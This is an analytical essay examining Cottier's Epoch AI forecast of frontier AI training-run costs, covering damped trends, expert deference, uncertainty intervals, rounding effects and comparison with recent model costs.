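Broadcom, which profits when more of these chips go into service, agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying. Google gave similar support for the data centres. The other $4.5 billion of the chip debt has no such protection, and its holders are repaid last. It pays 8.5% interest, while most of the protected debt pays 5.75%.

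Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing for frontier AI. That seems right for runs costing a few billion dollars. The chip debt spread over five years is about $7 billion a year before interest, so a 100-day run on all of those chips would cost about $2 billion, four times the assumed record.

The case is much weaker evidence about a $305 billion run. Lenders financed machines that can earn money from customers for years, and established companies promised to absorb some of the risk. Those companies' budgets are getting tight. According to Epoch AI, the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow or draw down savings to keep spending more.

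Even with enough money, developers need time to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a company investing up to $1 billion can buy chips within about half a year. A project of $10 billion to $30 billion needs a very large data centre or a power plant, which takes two to three years. If a developer waited to see whether each system was worth the money before ordering one ten times larger, a lead time of two and a half years would limit growth to 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Developers can order earlier, but then they commit tens of billions of dollars before they know whether the previous system was worth it.

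### Damping a trend

A ceiling forces a forecaster to guess where growth stops. Statisticians who forecast sales and economic data often make a gentler assumption, that a trend weakens a little every year. Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie developed a standard version of this in 1985, called the damped trend. Applied to the logarithm of cost, it is

log10(cost after h years) = log10(cost now) + g × (φ + φ² + … + φ^h)

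Here g is the measured growth rate and φ is a number between 0 and 1. With φ = 0.9, growth is 10% slower each year than the year before. With φ = 1, the formula is an ordinary extrapolation.

Gardner and McKenzie found that damping made forecasts more accurate than extending a straight line, especially further ahead, where straight lines tend to overshoot. The M competitions, organised by the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis, support this finding. Forecasters predict the hidden final part of many real data series, 3,003 in the third competition and 100,000 in the fourth. In both, the damped version of a standard method was more accurate on average than the undamped one.

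This is decent evidence for lowering a measured growth rate, and for lowering it more when the forecast reaches further ahead, but it is much weaker evidence for how much to lower it. The competitions mostly used business, economic and population data, and they tested yearly forecasts only six years ahead. Forecasters also usually estimate φ from each series, and an estimate from training costs would give little or no damping because those costs have grown faster since 2020 than over the longer period since 2016.

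Some exponential trends also last a very long time. Lohn and Musser cite estimates that the amount of computing a dollar buys has doubled every 2.3 years on average since the 1940s, and a forecaster who had damped that trend in 1960 would have been badly wrong. Spending, however, can't keep taking a larger share of the economy forever.

The table applies damping to growth of 0.54 OOMs a year, starting from a $500 million run.

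| φ | Average growth over 5 years | Over 10 years | Over 15 years | Cost after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.37 | $160 trillion |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.26 | $3.6 trillion |
| 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.19 | $310 billion |
| 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.14 | $61 billion |

Mild damping isn't enough, since with φ = 0.95 a single run would cost several times US GDP after 15 years. With φ = 0.85, it would cost close to 1% of today's GDP. A forecaster who finds that second path plausible should use a constant rate of about 0.19 if transformative AI is 15 years away and 0.34 if it is five years away. The 15-year rate is almost exactly Cottier's final answer.

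## Adjusting for judgement and for what other experts think

A ceiling or a damped trend gives a forecaster a reason to go below the measured growth rate, but the size of the cut is a judgement. Based on his own reading of the evidence, Cottier first lowered his combined rate of 0.39 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year by 25%, to 0.29, which he rounded to 0.3. He then deferred more strongly to Cotra and lowered the 0.39 by 50% instead, which gave his final answer of 0.2.

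Both percentages are measured from 0.39, so the second includes the first. The drop from 0.29 to 0.2 is a further cut of about a third. In his report for Epoch AI, Cottier says he chose the size of both cuts by intuition, and that the second was not "a principled calculation".

These intuitions greatly change the predicted cost. For a run that costs $100 million today, the predicted cost in ten years is about $800 billion at 0.39, $80 billion at 0.29 and $10 billion at 0.2. The intuitions have less effect on the published rates, because he rounded those to one decimal place. Any first cut between about 10% and 36% would have given 0.3, and any second cut between about 36% and 62% would have given 0.2.

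### Independent impressions and all-things-considered views

Cottier calls 0.3 his independent impression and 0.2 his all-things-considered view, terms he took from Michael Aird's *Independent impressions* (2021), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. An independent impression is what a person would believe if they gave no weight to whether other people agree or disagree with them. They can still use other people's reasons, as far as they know them. An all-things-considered view also takes into account what others believe and how trustworthy their judgement seems.

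Suppose Cottier reads Cotra's argument that companies will struggle to fund training runs above $1 billion. If the argument convinces him, it can lower his independent impression. If it doesn't convince him but he lowers his estimate anyway because Cotra has studied the question for longer, he is deferring to her, and the change belongs only in his all-things-considered view.

The idea is older than Aird's post. The forum's wiki entry, *Independent impression*, traces it to 2008, when Rolf Nelson complained on the blog Overcoming Bias that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before they had factored in everyone else's. Hal Finney asked readers for a name, and Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested "independent impression". In 2017, Gregory Lewis separately drew the same distinction, between "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered".

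In 2009, Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk proposed a stricter version, in which an impression uses only evidence that the person has verified. The economist Robin Hanson liked the proposal but doubted that the line between impressions and beliefs was clear. He asked whether a fact that someone has just looked up in an encyclopedia is their impression or their belief.

Cottier's 0.3 has this problem. He took his compute figures from a database and many of his chip prices from news reports, and he writes that he "deferred to Cotra" on the spending ceiling of 1% of GDP. Cotra's case for a slowdown after 2025 also persuaded him to lower the rate. Aird's definition allows him to be persuaded by an argument, but this means Cotra had already influenced the 0.3 before Cottier deferred to her number.

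### Why publish both

Aird recommends keeping track of both an independent impression and an all-things-considered view, being willing to state the independent impression when it differs from the experts' views, and always making clear which is which. Aird uses the all-things-considered view for decisions.

The main reason to report independent impressions is to avoid information cascades, in which people adjust their opinions towards those they have already heard and later listeners mistake the resulting agreement for new evidence. Anyone combining several forecasts therefore needs the independent ones, but the all-things-considered forecast is better for someone who has to act on a single forecast and has no time to study the subject.

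Readers can easily mistake a model's output for the overall view of the people who supplied its inputs. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, which forecasts transformative AI, gives a median date of 2036 with its default inputs. But *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* points out that those inputs extrapolate past trends and aren't the all-things-considered view of Epoch AI's staff. The two can differ greatly. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' answers on computing costs, spending and algorithms into Cotra's model, it gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, whereas the median superforecaster, when asked directly, said 3.75%.

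Cottier published both views for the starting cost as well as the growth rate. Deferring to others raised the starting cost but lowered the growth rate:

| | Independent impression | All-things-considered view |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at the start of 2025 | $200 million | $380 million |
| Growth (OOMs a year) | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Cost at the start of 2035 | $200 billion | $38 billion |
| Year the cost reaches 1% of 2021 US GDP | 2036 | 2040 |

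The all-things-considered view predicts higher costs until the two paths cross in late 2027, and lower costs after that. Combining the starting cost from one column with the growth rate from the other would produce a forecast that Cottier did not make.

He based the higher starting cost on a rough calculation. An outside estimate for Google's PaLM model was $23.1 million at cloud prices, or $10.4 million after a 55% discount. His own figure, after correcting a known bias, was $6.4 million. The discounted estimate is about 1.6 times his, which he rounded up to 2. Readers can see how he got this number and replace any part of the calculation, but he gave no such calculation for the cut from 0.3 to 0.2.

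Keeping the two views apart is also difficult in practice. Several commenters on Aird's post expected people to mix them up, because a person who relies on an expert's conclusion for long enough starts to think of it as their own. Publishing the independent number before reading what others have concluded would help. Cottier had used Cotra's work throughout, so he couldn't do this.

### The weight on Cotra's number

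Cottier didn't say how much weight he gave Cotra, but his figures imply a weight if one treats his final answer as an average of his independent impression and her long-run rate of 0.15:

w = (independent − final) / (independent − Cotra) = (0.3 − 0.2) / (0.3 − 0.15) = 0.67

The unrounded figures, 0.2925 and 0.195, give 0.68. Cotra's number therefore gets about two thirds of the weight and Cottier's own analysis gets one third. Using the slower growth in Cotra's spreadsheet, 0.12 OOMs a year, lowers the weight on her number to about 56%.

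This is an interpretation, since Cottier may simply have felt that half of 0.39 was about right. It also works only for a forecast that starts in 2025, because Cotra's path from mid-2022 averages about 0.26, and no average of 0.29 and 0.26 can be as low as 0.2.

Cotra's influence may be greater than two thirds. The independent impression was 41% of the way from the original 0.39 to 0.15, and the final answer was 81% of the way. Cottier based the move to the independent impression partly on Cotra, but also on his own sense of what a company would spend by 2035 and on Lohn and Musser's argument that earlier growth was unsustainable. Cotra's share of the total is therefore somewhere between 67% and 81%.

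### Counting the same expert twice

Now suppose a third forecaster has no strong opinion and decides to average the published experts. She finds Cottier's 0.2 and Cotra's 0.15 and settles on 0.175. She believes she has given each of them half the weight. But two thirds of Cottier's half came from Cotra, so Cotra's real weight is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.83

That leaves 17% for Cottier's analysis, including everything he learned from the cost data. If the third forecaster had used his independent impression, she would nominally have got the equal split she intended.

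| Forecast | Growth (OOMs a year) | Weight on Cotra | Weight on Cottier's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of Cotra's 0.15 and Cottier's 0.2 | 0.175 | 83% | 17% |
| Average of Cotra's 0.15 and Cottier's 0.3 | 0.225 | 50% | 50% |

The difference of 0.05 changes the predicted cost of a $100 million run after ten years from about $18 billion to $5.6 billion.

The mistake gets harder to spot as more forecasters average earlier estimates. A fourth forecaster who averages 0.15, 0.2 and 0.175 also gets 0.175. He sees three experts who seem to agree on a narrow range, but all three numbers depend mostly on one person's guess about borrowing and project costs in 2040.

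Forecasters can solve this by averaging experts' independent impressions and deferring only once, at the end. If an expert has published only an all-things-considered view, a forecaster can recover the independent one if the expert also stated how much weight they gave to others' views. For example, an expert who put two thirds of the weight on others' estimate of 0.15 and arrived at 0.2 had an independent estimate of 0.3. If the expert didn't state the weight, the forecaster can only ask them.

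### The case for deferring

Cotra probably knew things about future spending that Cottier didn't. Cottier's data covered what developers had paid up to 2022, but the forecast depends on what they will be willing and able to pay later. Cotra had studied how much money large technology companies could raise and how much of it could go to a final training run. Cottier relied on what he called a "very rough intuitive sense" of reasonable spending. Someone who has spent less time on a question should usually expect to learn from someone who has spent more, even if they can't identify the flaw in their own reasoning.

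The second argument is that averaging partly cancels errors, so it can help even if Cotra isn't the better forecaster. If two people's errors are independent and unbiased, an equal average is more accurate than the first person's estimate unless the second person's typical error is more than 1.7 times as large. With two thirds of the weight on the second person, the limit is 1.4 times. So even if Cotra's number was somewhat worse than Cottier's, his final answer would still be better on average than his independent impression. But two thirds would be the ideal weight only if her typical error were about 70% of his.

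Deferring to experts can also save effort. A commenter on Aird's post gives the example of a doctor who prescribes medicine for a minor ailment, where checking the doctor's reasoning would take the patient more effort than it is worth. The same is true for most people who need a growth rate for training costs.

### The case against

Errors cancel only if they are in opposite directions. If the true growth rate is 0.4, moving from 0.3 to 0.2 would double Cottier's error. Forecasters who share data and methods tend to be wrong in the same direction, and AI forecasters share a lot of both. Cottier and Cotra used the same assumptions for hardware lifetime and for the spending ceiling. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, both Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and GATE, a later model from Epoch AI, reuse part of Cotra's method. If the errors in two forecasts have a correlation of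 0.5, the limit of 1.4 in the calculation above falls to about 1.2.

Averaging forecasts doesn't remove an error that the forecasters share. One question in the 2022 forecasting tournament asked about the future price of computing. On one team, five of the eight forecasters used faulty data, and many had relied on the same outdated Wikipedia article, so most of them predicted future prices that were higher than those already available. On the cost of training runs, Hadshar quotes a team whose higher estimates followed Cotra, so their agreement with her didn't independently support her number.

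An expert's number can also be a guess, even when the rest of their work is careful. Cotra's growth rate of 0.15 comes from two amounts she guessed, one for 2025 and one for 2040. She published her reasoning in full, and Cottier had already accounted for it in his independent impression. By Aird's definitions, he could then defer only to her judgement in choosing those amounts.

An expert can also be more reliable on some questions than on others. Cotra did much better on spending than on algorithms. She expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, while Astral Codex Ten reports a later estimate of 200%. She had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of her model. Her success on spending supports Cottier's decision to defer to her forecast, but it covers only the years before 2025, and he used her forecast for the years after.

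The estimate also depends on whom one defers to. If Cottier had given two thirds of the weight to the tournament's superforecasters, whose growth rate was 0.04 OOMs a year, instead of to Cotra, his final rate would have been about 0.12 and the predicted cost after ten years $1.6 billion instead of $10 billion. Experts in the tournament, most of whom did not specialise in AI, tended to be closer to Cotra.

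On balance, Cotra's number deserved some weight, because she had studied the financing of large projects much more closely than Cottier had. But two thirds seems too much, because he had already counted the arguments supporting her number. Equal weights would give 0.22, and a cost after ten years of about $16 billion. Cottier's published answer of 0.2 is easier to defend than the two-thirds weight, because any weight on Cotra's number above about 30% gives a result that rounds to 0.2.

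### Evidence from companies that adjust forecasts

Businesses routinely adjust statistical forecasts by hand, as Cottier did. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) tested whether this helps, using more than 60,000 sales forecasts from a retailer and three manufacturers, one each of medicines, food and cleaning products.

The researchers described their design in an earlier working paper, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006). Software first extrapolated each product's past sales. Staff from forecasting, marketing, production and sales then met to discuss the result and information such as planned promotions, and agreed on a final forecast. The researchers compared both forecasts, made one month ahead (one week at the retailer), with actual sales. The working paper covers 66,068 forecasts for 1,536 products, but staff changed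 only about 12,500 of the forecasts. The retailer, which supplied most of the data, changed about one in ten of its forecasts, while the manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of theirs.

At the three manufacturers, the changes reduced average forecast error by 3.6 percentage points, according to Fildes and Goodwin (2007) in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*. Large changes tended to help, while small ones often did harm. Direction mattered even more than size. Over a third of the upward changes should have been downward, and if staff had made only their downward changes, average error would have fallen by more than 20 points.

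The retailer's upward changes appeared to make its forecasts much less accurate, raising the average error from 32% to 65%. But its staff were often estimating how much stock they needed to avoid running out, rather than how much they expected to sell. The same confusion could arise with training costs if a company raised the growth rate to avoid budgeting too little and then called the result its best guess.

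Newer evidence is less encouraging about judgement in general. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of the products. Downward changes again did better than upward ones, particularly when they were large. There was only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of information the software lacked, and they often seemed to react to irrelevant cues.

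Cottier's cuts were large downward adjustments, the kind that did best. He also had a specific reason that a regression on past costs can't include, namely that spending will eventually run into economic limits. He wrote his reasons down, as Fildes and Goodwin recommend, which none of the four companies they studied did effectively.

Even so, these studies only weakly support cutting a growth rate by 25% or 50%. Fildes and Goodwin think that downward changes do well because people are too optimistic about sales, so someone who lowers a forecast usually has a good reason. It isn't clear that forecasters of training costs share that bias, and the superforecasters erred in the other direction. Large changes probably do well for a similar reason. Staff need some courage to make them, so they do it mainly when they have reliable information, and a forecaster doesn't gain such information by choosing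 a large cut.

The adjustments also differ greatly in size. The manufacturers' median downward change was 14% of the next month's forecast, whereas halving a growth rate of 0.39 lowers the predicted cost after ten years by about 99%. Their staff also saw within weeks whether a change had helped, and could learn from thousands of earlier ones. Cottier made a single forecast that may take decades to resolve, so he had no record from which to learn whether he tends to cut too much or too little.

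## Stating the uncertainty

In his report for Epoch AI, Cottier gave a 90% interval with every growth rate, from the first regression to his final estimate of 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, which has an interval of 0.1 to 0.3. He labelled them all "90% CI", but they allow for different errors, so anyone who uses one needs to know which errors it leaves out.

### What an interval can cover

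A forecast growth rate can be wrong for at least four reasons:

- Sampling error: another set of systems from the same years would have given a different slope.
- Data error: the figures for compute, prices or utilisation are wrong.
- Disagreement between methods: another reasonable way of costing or choosing systems gives a different rate.
- Doubt about the future: costs may stop following the past trend.

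The table shows what each of Cottier's intervals allows for.

| Growth (OOMs a year) | 90% interval | Width | What the interval covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.45–0.57 | 0.12 | Sampling error and random errors in compute |
| 0.49 | 0.37–0.56 | 0.19 | The same, plus disagreement between Methods 1 and 2 |
| 0.39 | 0.13–0.55 | 0.42 | The same, plus disagreement about which systems to count |
| 0.3 | 0.1–0.4 (0.10–0.41 before rounding) | 0.31 | The row above, multiplied by 0.75 |
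| 0.2 | 0.1–0.3 (0.065–0.275 before rounding) | 0.21 | The 0.39 row, multiplied by 0.5 |

The regression with the most data gives the narrowest interval, but that interval also leaves out the most uncertainty. Cottier's estimates for shorter periods ranged from 0.44 to 0.58, beyond both ends of the interval. Some of that spread is chance, because shorter periods contain fewer systems, but it still shows how little of the uncertainty the interval covers.

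Data errors add little to the width of the interval. When Cottier randomly changed each system's compute, the ends of the interval moved by at most 0.01, because independent errors in 124 systems mostly cancel out. For the same reason, a growth rate can be much more certain than any of the cost estimates used to calculate it. Cottier and colleagues think the true cost of a model trained on GPUs could be from 0.3 to 4 times their estimate, yet they put yearly growth between 2.0x and 2.9x.

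The interval does not account for errors that drift in one direction. The possible rise in utilisation is worth about 0.04 a year, which is two thirds of the distance from 0.51 to either end of the interval.

Only the 0.39 accounts for any uncertainty about the future, and it does so only in part, because the mixture behind it allows for either of two past trends to continue but not for something new. By contrast, when Epoch AI projects how many models will pass regulatory compute thresholds, it varies investment between named scenarios and, within each scenario, uses probability distributions for inputs such as hardware price-performance and the length of training runs. Readers can then see how much of the spread comes from measurement and how much from not knowing what investors will do.

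### Surprises that add up

Regression treats a year of unusually high spending as a temporary departure from the trend line. But a developer that has built a much larger cluster than expected will probably use it as the starting point for planning the next one, so the departure may be permanent.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, model the costs of technologies this way. The logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant trend plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If a forecaster estimates the trend from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the average squared error is proportional to

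τ + τ²/m

The τ term comes from future shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated trend. Cottier's data span about 13 years, so for a forecast 15 years ahead the two terms are 15 and 17.3. Future shocks therefore account for nearly half of the squared error, and an interval for the slope leaves them out.

The effect on a growth rate depends on the size of the shocks. In Farmer and Lafond's data, yearly shocks had a standard deviation of about 0.10 OOMs for transistors and 0.36 for DNA sequencing. With 13 years of data, transistor-sized shocks would make average growth over the next 15 years uncertain by 0.07 OOMs per year either way, and shocks the size of DNA sequencing's would make it uncertain by 0.24. Cottier's main regression has a margin of 0.06. Neither technology is a close analogue, because training cost also depends on companies' decisions, but both suggest that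 the regression interval is too narrow for a forecast.

Farmer and Lafond tested their model by making 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies from past dates, up to 20 years ahead, and comparing them with what happened. The errors grew with the length of the forecast about as the model predicted, once the model allowed shocks in one year to carry over into the next. Some technologies had sudden changes of trend, but not often enough to make forecasting hopeless. This mildly supports extrapolating at all, but it doesn't help with a spending ceiling, because a falling price has no equivalent limit.

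### The interval that shrank

When Cottier halved 0.39 to get 0.2, he also halved both ends of the interval, so its width fell from 0.42 to 0.21. This made the result look twice as precise, even though he had just added a guess about the future to an estimate of the past.

There is a case for halving the interval. Multiplying an uncertain number by a fixed one shrinks its spread in proportion, so the halved interval is correct if future growth will be exactly half of past growth. Subtracting 0.195 from the estimate and both ends of the interval would have kept the full width, but the interval would then run from −0.07 to 0.36, which gives real weight to a long decline in training costs.

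New evidence can also legitimately narrow an interval. A forecaster who believes in a spending ceiling should think growth of 0.55 is unlikely to last for decades. Cottier's final interval is roughly compatible with his separate judgement that a $200 billion run by 2035 was more than 10% but not more than 50% likely. His final estimates of the 2025 cost and of growth imply a chance of about 13%.

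However, the defence needs the multiplier to be exactly 0.5, and Cottier said that he chose it by intuition. Suppose he was 90% sure that the right multiplier was between 0.25 and 0.75. If the past rate has mean m and standard deviation s_m, and the multiplier has mean k and standard deviation s_k, the variance of their product is

s² = k² × s_m² + m² × s_k² + s_m² × s_k²

as long as the two are independent. Treating both as roughly normal, this gives a 90% interval of 0.05 to 0.34. Its width is 0.29, compared with the 0.21 that Cottier's method gives. To keep the original width of 0.42, the multiplier would have to range from about 0.06 to 0.94, which amounts to having almost no idea how much growth will slow. So some narrowing was reasonable, but Cottier narrowed the interval too much.

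### What rounding did

Halving 0.13 gives 0.065, which Cottier rounded to 0.1. The rounding raised the low end of the interval by more than half. Over 15 years, growth of 0.065 multiplies a cost by 9, and growth of 0.1 multiplies it by 32.

Rounding also hid the interval's asymmetry. Before rounding, the interval extended 0.13 below the central estimate and 0.08 above it, because the slow large-scale trend had stretched the mixture downwards. After rounding, it extended 0.1 each way. A reader of the published figures would conclude that Cottier thought large errors were equally likely in either direction, but his calculation left more room for slow growth.

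He seems to have used a different convention elsewhere. The regression on large-scale systems gave 0.16 to 0.34, which he published as 0.1 to 0.4. Rounding to the nearest tenth would have given 0.2 to 0.3, so he probably rounded outwards. His report therefore gives "0.1 to 0.4" both as the result of a regression on 25 systems and as his independent impression about the future.

### Compounding

An interval of 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude per year implies a wide range of future costs, though it looks fairly precise. Over 15 years, growth of 0.1 multiplies a cost by 32 and growth of 0.3 multiplies it by about 32,000. A $100 million training run would then cost between $3 billion and $3 trillion.

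The average of these possible costs is much higher than the middle one. If the growth rate follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the cost after T years follows a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, and

mean cost / median cost = exp((2.303 × s × T)² / 2)

where 2.303 is the natural logarithm of 10. An interval of 0.1 to 0.3 implies that s is about 0.061.

| Years ahead | Cost multiplier at 0.1 | At 0.2 (the median) | At 0.3 | Mean cost divided by median cost |
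|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2x | 10x | 32x | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10x | 100x | 1,000x | 2.7 |
| 15 | 32x | 1,000x | 32,000x | 9 |
| 20 | 100x | 10,000x | 1,000,000x | 50 |

If the cost of a training run starts at $100 million, its median after 15 years is $100 billion and its mean is about $900 billion. Constant growth of 0.2 orders of magnitude per year would lead to the median, and 0.26 would lead to the mean. Either rate could reasonably be called the best guess.

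Another problem with the mean is that it depends mostly on outcomes that a spending ceiling would rule out. If no run can cost more than $233 billion, the mean falls from about $900 billion to about $120 billion, while the median stays at $100 billion. A forecaster who reports a mean therefore has to say what limit they assumed.

Farmer and Lafond forecast the median cost for similar reasons. They point out that the mean depends on the estimated variance, and that it grows without limit as the forecast extends further into the future, because the trend itself is uncertain. The median is also convenient because the median growth rate gives the median cost and, if the starting cost is known, the median date at which cost reaches a given level, which isn't true of means.

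The median isn't right for every purpose, however. A fund that expects to pay a fixed share of the final cost should base its budget on the mean. Someone who wants to know whether a university or a small country could afford the run needs the probability that the cost stays below what that institution or country can spend.

Cottier's 0.2 is half of his mixture's mean. Halving the median would have given about 0.22, which also rounds to 0.2, but he doesn't say in his report whether the final figure is meant to be a mean or a median.

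His starting cost is even less clear. He estimates $380 million for 2025, with a 90% interval of $55 million to $1.5 billion. If the cost is lognormal, that interval implies a median of about $287 million and a mean of about $480 million, so his $380 million matches neither.

### From a rate to a date

Many readers care less about the growth rate than about when training will cost a certain amount. The number of years is

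T = D / g

where D is the distance from the starting cost to the target in OOMs and g is the growth rate. From $380 million to Cottier's ceiling of $233 billion, D is 2.79. Growth of 0.2 covers that distance in 14 years, growth of 0.3 in 9 years and growth of 0.1 in 28. An error of 0.1 therefore costs five years in one direction and 14 in the other.

An interval that is too narrow makes projected dates look far too certain. Starting from Minerva in 2022, Cottier extended the all-systems trend of 0.49 and got 2032, with a 90% interval of 2031 to 2036. The large-scale trend gave 2047, with an interval of 2035 to 2071. He didn't accept the first interval, since his best guess was 2040, with an interval of 2033 to 2062.

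#### Why the simulation gave absurd dates

Cottier first tried to calculate the interval for his best guess by simulation, drawing a random growth rate each time and dividing by it. He got what he called "nonsensical results", such as predictions of 100 years.

A prediction of 100 years implies growth of 0.028 a year, and a normal distribution with a 90% interval of 0.1 to 0.3 produces a rate that low about once in 400 draws, so such a prediction doesn't indicate a fault in the software. Rates closer to zero give predictions of thousands of years. The distribution of dates has no mean, so the average of the simulated dates never settles down, however many draws the computer makes.

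Negative growth rates distort the results more. A falling cost never reaches the ceiling, but dividing by a negative rate gives a date before 2025. A simulation that keeps these draws therefore counts them among the earliest arrivals, when they should be counted among the latest. The remedy is to record them as "never" and report the median and percentiles, which a few extreme values barely affect.

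#### Why pairing the extremes is too wide

Cottier solved the problem by substituting the ends of the growth interval instead of the whole distribution. To get the late date, he used the slowest growth and then took the late end of the dates that it produced, which reflects a low starting cost. For the early date he did the reverse. The arithmetic is easy to check:

- $55 million growing at 0.1 reaches $233 billion after 36 years, in 2061.
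- $1.5 billion growing at 0.3 reaches it after 7 years, in 2032.

These dates are within a year of the 2062 and 2033 that Cottier published. But if the starting cost and the growth rate are independent, there is only a 0.25% chance that both fall in the worst 5%. Pairing the extremes would be right only if a high starting cost always came with fast growth and a low one with slow growth. Cottier noted that his intervals might be too wide.

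#### A joint calculation

The alternative below is a recalculation from Cottier's inputs, not a result he published. It doesn't require division. A run reaches the ceiling within t years if g × t is at least D, and if g and D are independent and normal, then g × t − D is normal too. So

P(ceiling reached within t years) = Φ((m × t − d) / √(s_D² + s_g² × t²))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, m and s_g are the mean and standard deviation of growth, and d and s_D are those of the distance. Cottier's published intervals imply m = 0.2, s_g = 0.061, d = 2.91 and s_D = 0.44. The mean distance d is slightly more than 2.79 because it starts from the median cost of $287 million.

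Solving for t at probabilities of 5%, 50% and 95% gives 9, 15 and 30 years, to the nearest year. The 90% interval is therefore about 2034 to 2055, eight years shorter than the published interval of 2033 to 2062, which contains about 95% of the probability under the same formula.

Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the growth rate. If Cottier had known the 2025 cost to be exactly $287 million, the interval would still have been 2035 to 2054.

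The last row of the next table uses the wider growth interval of 0.05 to 0.34, which accounts for uncertainty in the size of the cut.

| Calculation | Early end (5%) | Central estimate | Late end (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, pairing the extremes | 2033 | 2040 | 2062 |
| Joint, with growth of 0.1 to 0.3 | 2034 | 2040 | 2055 |
| Joint, with unrounded growth of 0.065 to 0.275, centred on 0.195 | 2034 | 2040 | 2058 |
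| Joint, with growth of 0.05 to 0.34 | 2033 | 2040 | 2086 |

Cottier's two shortcuts partly offset each other, because pairing the extremes made his interval of dates too wide and scaling the growth interval made it too narrow. If the cut is as uncertain as the last row assumes, scaling caused a much larger error than pairing, and a forecaster should take seriously that training costs might not reach the ceiling until late in the century. The early end of the interval hardly changes, because when growth is fast, even a large change in the rate shifts the date by only a few years.

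### Labels

A mislabelled interval can mislead as badly as a miscalculated one. In an early version of their paper, Cottier and colleagues reported that training costs had grown 2.4x a year, with an interval of 2.0x to 3.1x. In a later version, Cottier and colleagues also report 2.4x, with an interval of 2.0x to 2.9x. It looks as though the estimate became more precise, but the first interval is a 95% interval and the second a 90% one. Putting both on the same footing, in OOMs a year, reverses the comparison:

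| Version | Models | Growth | As a 90% interval | As a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 45 | 0.39 | 0.31–0.47 | 0.29–0.48 (published) |
| Later | 41 | 0.38 | 0.29–0.47 (published) | 0.27–0.49 |

The standard deviation rose from about 0.048 to 0.055, so the later estimate is slightly less precise. It also uses four fewer models. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), the summary on Epoch AI's website, still gives the earlier interval.

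"CI" can mean confidence interval or credible interval. A 90% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value 90% of the time if researchers repeated the sampling. A 90% credible interval is a range that somebody believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value. The 2024 paper uses confidence intervals for its regressions and credible intervals for guesses such as how much of their time staff spent on a project. Cottier's 0.45 to 0.57 is a confidence interval, and his 0.1 to 0.3 must be a credible interval.

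Some figures have no interval, such as Epoch AI's 3.5x a year for training costs. Readers can estimate one by combining Epoch AI's interval for compute growth, 4x to 6x, with the published interval for chip performance per dollar. If the two errors are independent, the result is roughly 2.8x to 4.4x.

### Rules for reporting a growth rate

These examples suggest some practical rules for forecasters:

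- State which cost is growing, for which group of systems, and between which dates.
- Say whether the central figure is a mean or a median, and whether it describes growth, cost or a date.
- Give the interval's level, say whether it comes from data or from belief, and list the main errors it leaves out.
- If you adjust the central figure by judgement, put a range on the adjustment too, and recalculate the interval from both.
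- Keep at least two decimal places in OOMs a year until the last step. If you must round an interval further, round its ends outwards.
- Report future costs as medians and percentiles. If you need a mean, state the ceiling.
- Calculate dates from the full distributions of all inputs, and count zero or negative growth as "never".
- Publish the formula or the random seed. Cottier's online simulation gives slightly different answers each time someone opens it.

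Under these rules and the assumed range for the cut, Cottier's final forecast would read roughly as follows. From the start of 2025, the computing cost of the most expensive final training run grows by a median of 0.195 OOMs a year (90% credible interval 0.05 to 0.34) until it reaches $233 billion. The median date for reaching that cost is 2040, with a 5% chance that it comes before 2033 and a 5% chance that it comes after 2086 or never. The forecast assumes a constant growth rate and a fixed ceiling, and the interval doesn't account for error in either assumption.

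## How the 2023 best guess compares with costs up to 2026

Cottier's final forecast starts in January 2025, so there are now almost two years of training runs to compare it with. But developers rarely publish what a run cost, so outsiders have to estimate it, and how accurate the forecast appears depends on how they define cost.

### The forecasts

Cottier's report for Epoch AI gives three figures for the cost of the most expensive run at the start of 2025. Extrapolating from Minerva's $3.27 million in 2022 at 0.49 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year gives about $60 million. His independent impression was $200 million, and his all-things-considered view was $380 million. Cotra had forecast $1 billion. The table extends each figure at its own growth rate.

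| Forecast | Growth (OOMs a year) | Start of 2025 | December 2026 | Start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain extrapolation | 0.49 | $60 million | $530 million | $17 billion |
| Independent impression | 0.3 | $200 million | $760 million | $6.3 billion |
| All-things-considered view | 0.2 | $380 million | $920 million | $3.8 billion |
| Cotra | 0.15 | $1 billion | $1.9 billion | $5.6 billion |

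### What the largest runs cost

The next table lists models that, when released, had the highest training compute of any model with a public estimate. The 2025 compute figures come from *Power & grid demand*, a web page that republishes Epoch AI's data.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | $40 million, amortised |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | $30 million, amortised |
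| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 4 × 10^26 | $130 million to $1.2 billion, rented |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | $490 million |
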